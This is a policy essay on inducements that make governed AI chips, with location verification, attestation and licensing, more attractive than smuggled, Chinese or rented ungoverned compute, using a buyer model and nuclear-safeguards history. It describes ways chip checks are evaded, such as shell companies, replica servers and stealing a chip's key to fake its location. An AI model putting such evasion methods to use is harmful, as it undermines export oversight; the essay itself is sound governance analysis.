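# Policy levers that make governed AI chips more attractive than ungoverned alternatives

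## Governed chips, ungoverned alternatives and the levers proposed

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers and is faster when thousands of multiplications run at once. Most accelerators on sale are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that Nvidia and its rivals first sold for video games. Some accelerators now come with features or terms of sale that let an outside party verify their location, identity or use, or limit that use. These are governed chips. An ungoverned alternative is computing power without such features or terms, whether it comes from a smuggled, old or Chinese chip, or from one rented from an operator that doesn't check who its customers are or what they do.

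Governments that want some oversight of powerful AI hardware would like buyers to stay with governed chips, but many buyers would rather not. They may fear that trade secrets will leak or that a foreign government could switch the chips off, or simply dislike the paperwork, and a few have plans that the rules forbid. The value of unmonitored compute (computing power) is what a buyer would give up in price, performance or convenience to escape the checks. Since 2023 officials, researchers and Nvidia have proposed or tried inducements to offset that value, from easier export licences to preferred supply, but it is far from clear that they are large enough.

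### The chips and the export rules

Accelerators are easier to control than most goods because they have few suppliers and are bought in large orders. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these accelerators, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies TSMC with essential machines. The buyers are mainly cloud companies, AI developers and, increasingly, governments. A leading developer may use more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its models.

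The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". A year later BIS extended the rules to less capable chips and, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, widened the licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through other countries.

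Policy has since both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but four months later BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. By January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), the Trump administration had said it would allow sales of the H200 to China, with a 25% payment to the United States. The H200 is an Nvidia chip one generation behind the best. In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again, this time on rented computing power.

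These rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Analysts often use this kind of measure to convert other chips into H100-equivalents.

Officials mostly lose track of a chip once it has left the exporter. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributes two faults in export controls to this. The controls restrict harmless and harmful buyers alike, because nobody can tell the two apart after the sale. They are also cheap to evade, since a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need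 years to expose it. In one case the paper describes, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

### Checking a chip from a distance

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip, its firmware or its server that serves a security or governance purpose. The one closest to wide use is location verification, and in its favoured form it works like this:

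1. The verifier places landmark servers at known locations.
2. A landmark opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge, in effect a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the challenge with a private key unique to that chip and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, so a reply from some other machine fails.
4. The landmark times the round trip. No signal outruns light, so the distance to the chip is at most *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* the delay.
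5. Other landmarks do the same, and the overlap of their circles gives a region in which the chip must lie.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The Chinese mainland begins at about 2,000 km, so the chip is not there. The verifier learns nothing about what the chip is computing. If the reply took 20 milliseconds, the limit would be 3,000 km, which rules out very little, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could then assume the worst.

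An owner can always slow a reply down. Speeding one up is harder, but a private fibre line can be faster than the ordinary internet, which can distort the results of schemes that refine their location estimates by assuming typical internet delays. Stealing the chip's private key is the more serious attack, because an owner who can read it out of the chip can load it onto a machine in Malaysia and run the chip anywhere.

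Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because GPS signals do not reach into data centres and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, favours the timing method and estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer, citing the same institute, reports that the method would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million annually. Even the low end of that annual range exceeds the first estimate's total for several years. Both estimates are small compared with a trade worth billions, and a demonstration on H100s used servers from an existing cloud service rather than new ones.

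Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. A security module measures the firmware and signs the result with the chip's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement is genuine. According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Google already uses such a technique to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

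Metering records a chip's clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy use and data moved to memory. With signed totals, an owner could show, without handing over code or data, that a training run stayed below a legal threshold.

Offline licensing makes a chip's full performance depend on a renewable signed licence. The licence covers a set time or amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops. Each licence names one device and carries a rising serial number, so the owner cannot copy it to other chips or use it twice, and the chip does not need a constant network connection. The CNAS working paper distinguishes this from an at-will remote shutdown. The distinction holds when a government first turns hostile, because the chip keeps working normally until its licence runs out. But a wary buyer will notice that the government could then refuse to renew the licence, with nearly the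 same effect as a shutdown.

### The ungoverned alternatives

Diversion is the movement of exported chips to a destination or user that the export rules forbid, and smuggling is its simplest form. Diversion usually starts with a lawful sale to a distributor or shell company in a third country, which relabels the goods, ships them to China and disappears. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), US prosecutors allege that one intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks, and that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors. The allegations were unproven when Exame reported them. C4ADS, a non-profit, identified only $13.4 million of restricted chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's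 *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that little diversion is observed directly.

Buyers can get older chips without smuggling, and every accelerator sold before the mechanisms arrive adds to a stock that is harder to govern. O'Gara and colleagues therefore value methods that owners can retrofit. Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, shows the limits of retrofitting. It runs on the company's three latest generations (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offers cryptographic attestation only on the newer two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that when Nvidia first showed the location feature, it was still exploring support for Hopper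 and the older Ampere generation.

Chinese-made accelerators, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line and Cambricon's chips, are outside American oversight by design. Transformer judged in 2025 that they remained far behind in quality and scale. They also carry a legal risk outside China. In May 2025, BIS published guidance that using Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

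For several years, renting was the easiest of the four. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the guidance. Chinese companies could therefore, apparently lawfully, rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this demand with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand becoming top chip importers. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

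Under the November 2026 rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That threshold is about 760 H100s, less than 1% of a leading developer's cluster. Smaller rentals are still allowed. For larger ones, a supplier cannot simply claim not to have known, because BIS expects it to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers.

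Voluntary chip oversight is prone to adverse selection, because it attracts owners with nothing to hide while those who most want to avoid it leave first. Suppose that nine of ten buyers would pay 1% extra to escape the checks, and the tenth, who means to resell in China, would pay 50%. A 5% discount on governed chips wins over the nine, which brings coverage to 90% but misses the only buyer the scheme was meant to catch. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, notes that operators who dislike the opt-in tool can decline it. High uptake may still help inspectors by shortening the list of refusers, if they know who the refusers are.

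### Three groups of levers

Some levers reward those who make or buy governed chips. The best developed is conditional export licensing, which applies lighter export rules to products with specified security features and heavier rules to those without. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposes "advance export market commitments", in which the Commerce Department would promise chipmakers future access to foreign markets if they built in the features. O'Gara and colleagues see the same incentive but warn that regulators might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before relaxing any controls. Other levers reward buyers directly with larger quotas, government contracts, subsidies, better vendor support or higher priority for scarce chips.

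How much a lever rewards a buyer depends on what the buyer already had. The CNAS working paper suggests that exports of location-verified chips to the United Arab Emirates or Vietnam should have a presumption of approval, and that chips without verification should face a presumption of denial. But exports to those countries already had a presumption of approval when the paper appeared. A buyer in Abu Dhabi who accepted verification would therefore have gained nothing new, and the proposal would make verified chips more attractive only by making unverified ones harder to obtain.

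A different approach is to reduce the burden of governance, or the fear of it. That fear has a precedent in the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for officials to read the data, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s. The CNAS paper describes it as the design to avoid. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips, which Nvidia denies exist. Proposals include checks that disclose only an approximate location, software that owners install and can audit themselves, common technical standards, prizes for finding flaws, and binding guarantees against misuse. Hardware that supports verification while protecting a customer's AI model from theft would also fit this approach, since the buyer would benefit too.

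The remaining levers make ungoverned computing riskier or more awkward. BIS can put a company on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. Its warning about Ascend chips has a similar purpose. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre that refuses to supply information about its customers raises a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. A bill that has passed the Senate would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected from smugglers, according to the news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A vendor could also withhold drivers, repairs or updates from chips that fail a check. The Chip Security Act would go further and require a security mechanism on covered exports; timed pings are one of several options. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was negotiating the Act as part of the annual defence bill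 in November 2026.

### Four buyers

The same lever can be very valuable to one customer and worthless to another, so it helps to consider specific buyers.

A US hyperscale cloud company, one of the handful that run very large data centres in many countries, has little use for smuggled hardware. The November 2026 rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts recipients with headquarters in the United States, which only have to report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Under governance, the company could lose customers' confidence and running time, for instance if a false alarm took working chips out of service.

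A Southeast Asian neocloud, a smaller firm that specialises in renting out accelerators, gets no such exemption. It needs the licence and must identify its customers' ultimate owners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia also announced that non-US neoclouds will have to use Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. If Chinese tenants fill much of the neocloud's data centre, unmonitored compute is worth the rent they pay, which could be most of its revenue.

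The Gulf state-backed buyer already needs a US licence, as do importers in most of the Middle East. Money is probably not its main constraint. It wants the newest chips in bulk and some assurance that Washington will not cut off supply in a later dispute. It can also cite Huawei as an alternative in negotiations, whether or not it intends to buy Huawei's chips.

A Chinese AI laboratory is the hardest case. American rules bar it from the best US chips, governed or not. It may be able to buy H200s, though when Trump announced that he would allow the sales, analysts doubted that Beijing would let companies buy them. Otherwise it chooses among the ungoverned alternatives, often using several at once. Rewards for governed chips can't influence it unless Washington is willing to sell it some. That leaves mainly penalties, which affect the laboratory less than the smugglers and chip rental companies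 that supply it.

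## When an inducement changes a buyer's choice

Whether an inducement works depends on how the buyer compares a governed chip with the ungoverned alternative. Each chip has a performance q and a price p, and each unit of performance is worth v to the buyer over the chip's life. The subscripts g and u mark the governed and ungoverned chips. A governed chip costs the buyer c in compliance, mostly staff time and paperwork. It also brings an inducement b, which may be cash or something the buyer would pay for, such as earlier delivery. An ungoverned chip exposes the buyer to an expected loss r, the chance of a fine, seizure or cut-off multiplied by what it would cost. Finally, d is the value in dollars per chip that the buyer places on avoiding monitoring.

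The governed chip is then worth q_g v − p_g − c + b − d, and the alternative is worth q_u v − p_u − r. The buyer takes the governed chip when the first sum is larger, which rearranges to:

> d < (q_g − q_u)v − (p_g − p_u) − c + b + r

The right-hand side is the threshold, the largest dislike of monitoring that a buyer can have and still choose the governed chip. Policy can change most of the terms in the threshold, but d is hard even to observe, and a buyer bargaining for a bigger inducement has an incentive to exaggerate it.

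### A worked example

In an invented example, a governed chip performs at 100 and costs $35,000, while a rival maker's ungoverned chip performs at 60 and costs $20,000. The buyer values each unit of performance at $500. Compliance costs $500, the inducement is worth $1,000, and the expected loss from going ungoverned is also $1,000. The table gives the threshold for this case, for a rival chip improved to 80, and for a smuggled copy of the governed chip that sells at the same price and does not respond to checks.

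| Term, in dollars per chip | Rival at 60 | Rival at 80 | Smuggled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance advantage, (q_g − q_u)v | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Price difference, −(p_g − p_u) | −15,000 | −15,000 | 0 |
| Compliance cost, −c | −500 | −500 | −500 |
| Inducement, b | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss avoided, r | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Threshold | 6,500 | −3,500 | 1,500 |

Against the weaker rival, any buyer who would pay less than $6,500 to escape monitoring takes the governed chip. Nearly all of that threshold comes from the governed chip's performance advantage. Each point the rival gains lowers the threshold by $500, so a two-point gain cancels the inducement. The threshold reaches zero when the rival scores 73. At 80 it is negative, so even a buyer who doesn't mind monitoring chooses the rival.

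Buyers also value the performance advantage differently. A company short of electricity or floor space will pay a lot to get more work out of each chip. A company that runs small, undemanding jobs might value a unit of performance at only $300, so its threshold against the weaker rival would be −$1,500.

The governed chip and the smuggled copy perform identically, so the buyer's choice depends only on price, compliance cost, inducement and risk. A $1,000 inducement triples the threshold, from $500 to $1,500. A higher price for the smuggled copy also raises the threshold, which would be $11,500 if the copy cost $45,000. Tighter enforcement therefore makes the governed chip more attractive by raising both the buyer's risk and the smuggler's price.

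### Who gets the reward

Suppose 1,000 buyers want one chip each, and their dislike of monitoring ranges evenly from zero to $10,000. The alternative is the weaker rival chip. Without an inducement, the threshold is $5,500 and 550 buyers take the governed chip. With a $1,000 inducement, 650 do. The programme pays $650,000 to change 100 decisions, or $6,500 per decision, and 85% of the money goes to buyers who would have chosen the governed chip anyway.

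The best-studied programmes of this kind are environmental. Since the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered recognition or lighter regulation to companies that do more than the law requires. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) examines several of these programmes, including 33/50, which from 1991 asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Companies joined by sending a short letter promising a cut of any size, and the EPA sent them all the same certificate. Releases fell by more than half between 1988 and 1995, but 28% of the reduction credited to the programme came before it started. Between 1991 and 1994, members cut their releases by 49% and non-members by 30%. If members would otherwise have matched the non-members, about three-fifths of their cuts would have happened without the programme. The true share could be higher, since companies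 that already planned to cut had the most reason to join.

A government can't reward only the buyers who need persuading, because it can't tell who they are. In practice, the EPA screened for good behaviour, and Coglianese and Nash think politics explains this. An agency takes a risk when it gives favours to companies it is supposed to regulate, so the EPA attached tougher entry requirements to its larger rewards. As a result, the programmes with the largest rewards tended to have the fewest members. Performance Track, which offered fewer routine inspections and lighter reporting, had about 550 facilities after eight years. ISO 14001, a private standard for environmental management, had about ten times as many in the United States, though its requirements were similar and its rewards smaller.

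In the model's terms, the EPA raised both b and c, and the threshold depends on the difference between them. A chip buyer might reasonably prefer a small quota now to a large one that takes six months of certification.

### Who stays outside

The model also produces adverse selection, because the buyers who hold out are those with the highest d. In the example, the 350 holdouts would each pay between $6,500 and $10,000 to avoid monitoring. Winning them all over would take an inducement of $4,500, paid to all 1,000 buyers.

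*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a similar argument about access to AI models. Gomes expects that if governments restrict access and offer no alternative, users will move to offshore providers and illicit suppliers. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where auditors can see them, though people determined to evade oversight would still leave. Gomes also warns that elaborate rules can drive away honest users through false alarms and compliance costs. Gomes reasons from incentives and supports the argument with cases of smuggling, but does not measure how many users each policy would keep.

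The inequality also rests on the assumption that everyone who buys a governed chip will be governed. A buyer may instead collect the inducement and defeat the check. Let k be the cost of doing that, including the expected penalty. If k is $4,000 in the example, it is below the $6,500 threshold, so every buyer does better by tampering with a governed chip than by buying the rival chip. All 1,000 buyers then choose the governed chip, but only the 400 with a dislike below $4,000 leave the check working. The programme reports full uptake but oversees only 40% of the chips. A larger inducement would not raise that share; only making tampering harder or riskier would.

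In *Green Clubs*, a review of voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) call this problem shirking and list outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as remedies. These cost money, and stricter obligations deter some of the firms a programme hopes to recruit. One way to address this is to offer several levels of membership, as the LEED scheme for green buildings does with ratings from Certified to Platinum. A chip programme could likewise give a small reward for location checks alone and a larger one for metering, so that a buyer who objects only to metering could still accept location checks.

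Evidence is mixed on whether joining a voluntary environmental programme changes behaviour. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a study of about 3,700 US facilities, found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. Darnall, in research covered by EPOnline's *Study* (2008), concluded that if voluntary programmes are meant to make members improve more than non-members, "they are failing". ISO 14001 is one of the more demanding programmes, which may explain part of the difference. A monthly proof of a chip's location would at least be easier to audit than a promise to pollute less.

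### Reward or penalty

The inducement b and the expected loss r enter the inequality in the same way. Instead of paying $1,000 per governed chip, a government could raise an ungoverned buyer's chance of losing $50,000 from 2% to 4%. The threshold would still rise by $1,000, and the same 100 buyers would switch.

The reward costs the government $650,000. The penalty costs the government only the extra detection, but it also leaves buyers worse off, including the 100 who switch to governed chips. The 350 who keep buying ungoverned chips each expect to lose another $1,000. Detection could be expensive, because the government has to find ungoverned chips, whereas governed chips identify themselves. A reward also makes the governed chip more attractive relative to every alternative. A penalty on smuggling doesn't affect Chinese-made chips, so once smuggled chips are less attractive than Chinese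 ones, heavier penalties win no more buyers for the governed chip.

Export rules can make certified chips easier to buy than uncertified ones by tightening limits on uncertified chips or by loosening limits on certified ones. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS later declined to enforce, let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes cutting this limit to 200 in countries with a higher risk of smuggling, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. Burga also mentions the alternative of leaving existing limits alone and giving secure chips wider exemptions.

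Burga favours the restriction because it is safe for the United States, since exports will be no looser than before if the security features turn out to be easy to defeat. An importer would see it as losing 1,500 chips a year and then being offered them back on conditions. Chipmakers might also object, since they lose sales if buyers refuse. Over time, the restriction also pushes demand towards foreign suppliers and gives them room to grow, an objection Burga raises against blanket export bans. If a penalty adds $1,000 to the threshold today but the extra sales help a rival chip improve by two points, that improvement cancels the governed chip's gain.

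The harshest version denies chips to anyone who refuses oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement under which only countries that meet a new international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Companies that rejected domestic oversight could not accumulate enough of them to train the largest models. A buyer with no alternative would then have to choose between the governed chip and no chip, so the chip's whole value, $50,000 of work for $35,000 in the example, would become a reason to comply. This is a much stronger incentive than any plausible discount, but it lasts only as long as nobody else sells a good enough chip.

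### The fear of later tightening

Buyers may also doubt that the terms of the offer will stay the same. Chips last for years, and a government that asks only for a chip's approximate location today could ask for much more once the chip is installed.

Economists call this kind of problem hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain it with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a press $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 of running costs and $4,000 of fixed costs. Once the owner has installed the press, the only other customer there would pay $3,500. The publisher can now plead hard times and cut the payment to just over $3,500, and the owner's best option is to accept. The publisher can extract the $2,000 difference only because the owner has already committed the press.

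A data-centre owner is in a similar position after installing thousands of governed chips and writing software for them. The chip in the example does $50,000 worth of work over its life. If the owner could resell it for $30,000 soon after installation, it would accept up to $20,000 in new burdens before selling. The owner is worse off than the press owner in one respect, because a new rule built into the chip would also apply to the next owner and so lower the resale price. Unlike the publisher, the government may not make any money from this, but it gains control, which it may want more.

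A buyer who anticipates this will subtract the expected loss from the offer. With a 25% chance of a $20,000 loss, the threshold falls from $6,500 to $1,500, a drop of five times the value of the inducement. The buyer may also protect itself in the ways Klein and colleagues describe, by keeping standby facilities or investing less in anything that ties it to one partner. For a data centre, this could mean buying some Chinese chips alongside the American ones, or using software that runs on both. These precautions use up resources even if the government never tightens anything.

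Buyers have some grounds for this suspicion. CNAS's 2024 report on governable chips lists as advantages that officials could update export rules on chips through software and that features, once mandated, "need not be used immediately". Its 2024 working paper on the chip supply chain argues that blanket export controls must keep expanding because better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for a given dangerous capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location in order to function, and could limit direct sales to small buyers in favour of cloud access. These are proposals, not US policy, but a neocloud's lawyers would take them into account.

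The US government also recently showed how fast access can change, though with AI models rather than chips. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a government letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A second letter, on 26 June 2026, exempted certain trusted partners. International access to the more widely used of the two models resumed on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. Although the interruption was short, a foreign company that had built a product on the model would still have reason to estimate a higher risk of losing access next time.

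A regulator wants to be able to change the rules in response to new threats, but a buyer wants assurance that the rules will stay the same. Potoski and Prakash describe the same conflict in environmental programmes, where leaving is costly, so the sponsor may tighten the standards after firms have joined. They add that outsiders worry the sponsor will quietly relax the standards once the programme has a good name. A chip programme would face both worries. A promise never to change the rules would reassure buyers but alarm anyone who relies on the checks, so a sensible commitment would probably fix some things, such as what data the chip can send, and leave others open to change.

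Buyers also need a reason to trust the promise. Klein and colleagues distinguish contracts that a court or other outside body enforces from informal understandings that hold because a cheat would lose future business. The informal kind suits a chipmaker reasonably well, since it hopes to sell the same customer a new generation of chips every year or two. It suits a government less well, because officials leave office and a buyer cannot easily punish the United States by shopping elsewhere when most of the best chips are American. The chipmaker's reputation is also not enough if a government can order the company to change the firmware.

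A government or vendor could instead post a bond (economists also call it a hostage), something valuable that it forfeits if it breaks the deal. Suppose the buyer in the example would receive $15,000 per chip if the rules tightened beyond agreed limits. The buyer sees a 25% chance of this, so the guarantee is worth $3,750 to it and raises the threshold from $1,500 to $5,250. If the government knows the real chance is only 5%, the guarantee costs it an expected $750 per chip, whereas a cash inducement with the same effect would cost $3,750. A guarantee is cheaper for a government that means to keep its word than for one that doesn't, which is partly why a buyer might believe it. The difficulty is choosing who decides whether the government has broken the terms. Few foreign buyers would trust a US agency to do so, and Congress might not accept an outside arbitrator on a matter of national security.

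### Limits of the model

The model works best for a company that buys chips to make money. It treats buyers as independent, but as more of them accept the checks, the remaining holdouts become more conspicuous, which could raise r for them. It also treats d as fixed, but a check that reveals less, or that the owner can audit, would lower d directly.

State buyers are harder to describe in terms of b and d. A government may want computing power that no other state can interrupt, and it may accept slower chips at higher prices to get it. This could count as a very large d, but d may then rise with b. A bigger discount leaves a company better off, while a state may worry that the discount will make it more dependent on the country offering it. A state may also refuse an inspection that would barely affect it, because accepting would look like submission to people at home. Changing who controls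 the checks might then influence a state more than money would.

The inequality also doesn't cover a buyer whose own government forbids the purchase. If Beijing tells a Chinese laboratory not to buy American chips, a discount from Washington or Nvidia won't make the governed chip legal to buy. The laboratory could still buy one in secret, but the governed chip would then also carry an expected loss, and a chip that reports its location is hard to hide.

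## Nuclear supply in return for safeguards

Civil nuclear power is the longest-running example of trading technology for inspection. Since the 1950s, most countries that wanted foreign reactors and fuel have had to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect diversion of nuclear material. The buyers were states, a few of them wanted nuclear weapons, and the suppliers competed with one another, so a chip programme would face many of the same difficulties.

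### How the bargain developed

A 1946 law barred the United States from sharing nuclear technology even with allies, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, which offered other countries civilian nuclear technology if they accepted limits on its use. Congress made this possible with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 123 requires the United States to sign an agreement with a country before American companies can sell it reactors or fuel. At first American inspectors checked these exports. The IAEA opened in 1957 and took over most inspections during the 1960s. Belfield notes that its earliest safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

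The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made this exchange a general rule. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. Article III.2 bars suppliers from exporting nuclear material, or equipment designed to process or produce it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards.

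The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not list the equipment that required safeguards. A group of suppliers called the Zangger Committee therefore began meeting in 1971, and in 1974 it published a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers safeguards. But for a country outside the treaty, safeguards covered only the imported item and the material that came from it, so the country could buy an inspected reactor and still build an uninspected one.

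India exposed a worse gap in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the deal did not require inspections. The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which first met in 1975 and included France, then outside the NPT. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all their nuclear activities.

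Most proposals for governed chips resemble the nuclear supply rules before 1992. A location check covers only the chip that responds to it, not smuggled chips in the next hall. A full-scope version would sell governed chips only to buyers who let an inspector count every accelerator they own. This would close the gap but raise compliance costs for all buyers, including those with no smuggled chips.

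### Suppliers who undercut each other

In the 1970s, nuclear suppliers competed partly by offering enrichment and reprocessing technology that others refused to sell. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs.

Brazil bought its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which was short of enrichment capacity, stopped guaranteeing fuel for new foreign reactors, including Brazil's. The next year Brazil signed with West Germany for up to eight reactors and for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which the United States would not sell. Only one of the eight reactors has ever operated. Germany required IAEA safeguards, but Brazil was outside the NPT and later ran a separate enrichment programme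 that inspectors could not visit.

France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea depended on the United States for its defence and cancelled in 1976 under American pressure. Pakistan was more determined and refused to cancel. France withdrew from that sale in 1978, but by then Pakistan was already building centrifuges, another way to make material for a bomb, from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The pressure therefore worked only on the buyer with more to lose.

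Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, builds a theory from this kind of rivalry. Suppliers want sales, buyers want technology, and great powers try to limit the most dangerous transfers. Unless the suppliers form a cartel, new ones enter the market and buyers can play them off against each other. Gheorghe argues that this explains why the world has nine nuclear-armed states rather than the 25 or more that some analysts predicted. One response, published by the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF, offers the simpler explanation that the Indian test alarmed suppliers and made them more careful. If Gheorghe is right, chip suppliers will cooperate only when the strongest governments can make them, whereas if the response is right, a serious incident involving exported chips might be enough to bring about cooperation.

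### Tarapur and the cost of changing the terms

The fuel supply for India's Tarapur reactors is a real case of hold-up. Under a 1963 agreement, an American company built two reactors there, the United States promised to supply enriched fuel for 30 years, and India accepted safeguards on the plant. In 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of further exports, even under existing agreements. India refused because these safeguards would have required it to open its weapons-related facilities to inspection.

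President Carter approved more fuel in 1980, and the Senate let the shipment go by only two votes. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply Tarapur instead. France stopped when the contract ended in 1993, and China and then Russia later provided fuel. The American threat failed because India found another supplier whenever it needed one. India also built most of its later reactors to run on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment, so that foreign suppliers would have less power over them.

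In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from the full-scope rule. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors, but it kept the other eight closed and retained its weapons. The Bush administration had argued that American companies would win reactor sales. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for tighter nuclear controls, none has sold India a reactor since. One reason is a 2010 Indian law that can make suppliers liable for damages after an accident.

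The waiver brought more Indian reactors under inspection, but it also rewarded a country for holding out. China later sold Pakistan two more reactors, claiming that an older agreement exempted them from the full-scope rule. Chip buyers could also learn to hold out if the first governments to accept verification received worse terms than those that refused for a few years.

### The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Russian supply

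The United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment American officials came to call the "gold standard". It also accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 arrangement that gives IAEA inspectors access to more sites, including some the government has not declared. But the UAE had already announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium. The agreement made that choice binding, so it isn't evidence that access to American technology changed the UAE's decision.

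Saudi Arabia refused the same terms for more than a decade. It told the United States that it could turn to China or Russia, and companies from both countries, France and South Korea were bidding for its first two reactors. In July 2026 the Trump administration signed an agreement without either condition. The table compares the terms the three countries obtained.

| | India, 2008 | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
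|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Keeps its own plants | Gives it up | Possible after a two-year joint study |
| Additional Protocol | Signed later, in a weaker form | Required | Not required |
| Reach of inspections | Facilities India lists as civilian | All nuclear material, plus wider access under the Protocol | All nuclear material, plus wider access only at sites of US–Saudi cooperation |

The IAEA must give 24 hours' notice before inspecting the sites of US–Saudi cooperation, or two hours if its staff are already there. The Arms Control Association objects that inspectors would have no similar access to places Saudi Arabia has not declared, which is where a secret programme would be. Any enrichment would be limited to 5% at first and could rise to 20% after another study. The United States has no obligation to transfer enrichment technology, according to an administration memo described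 in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026).

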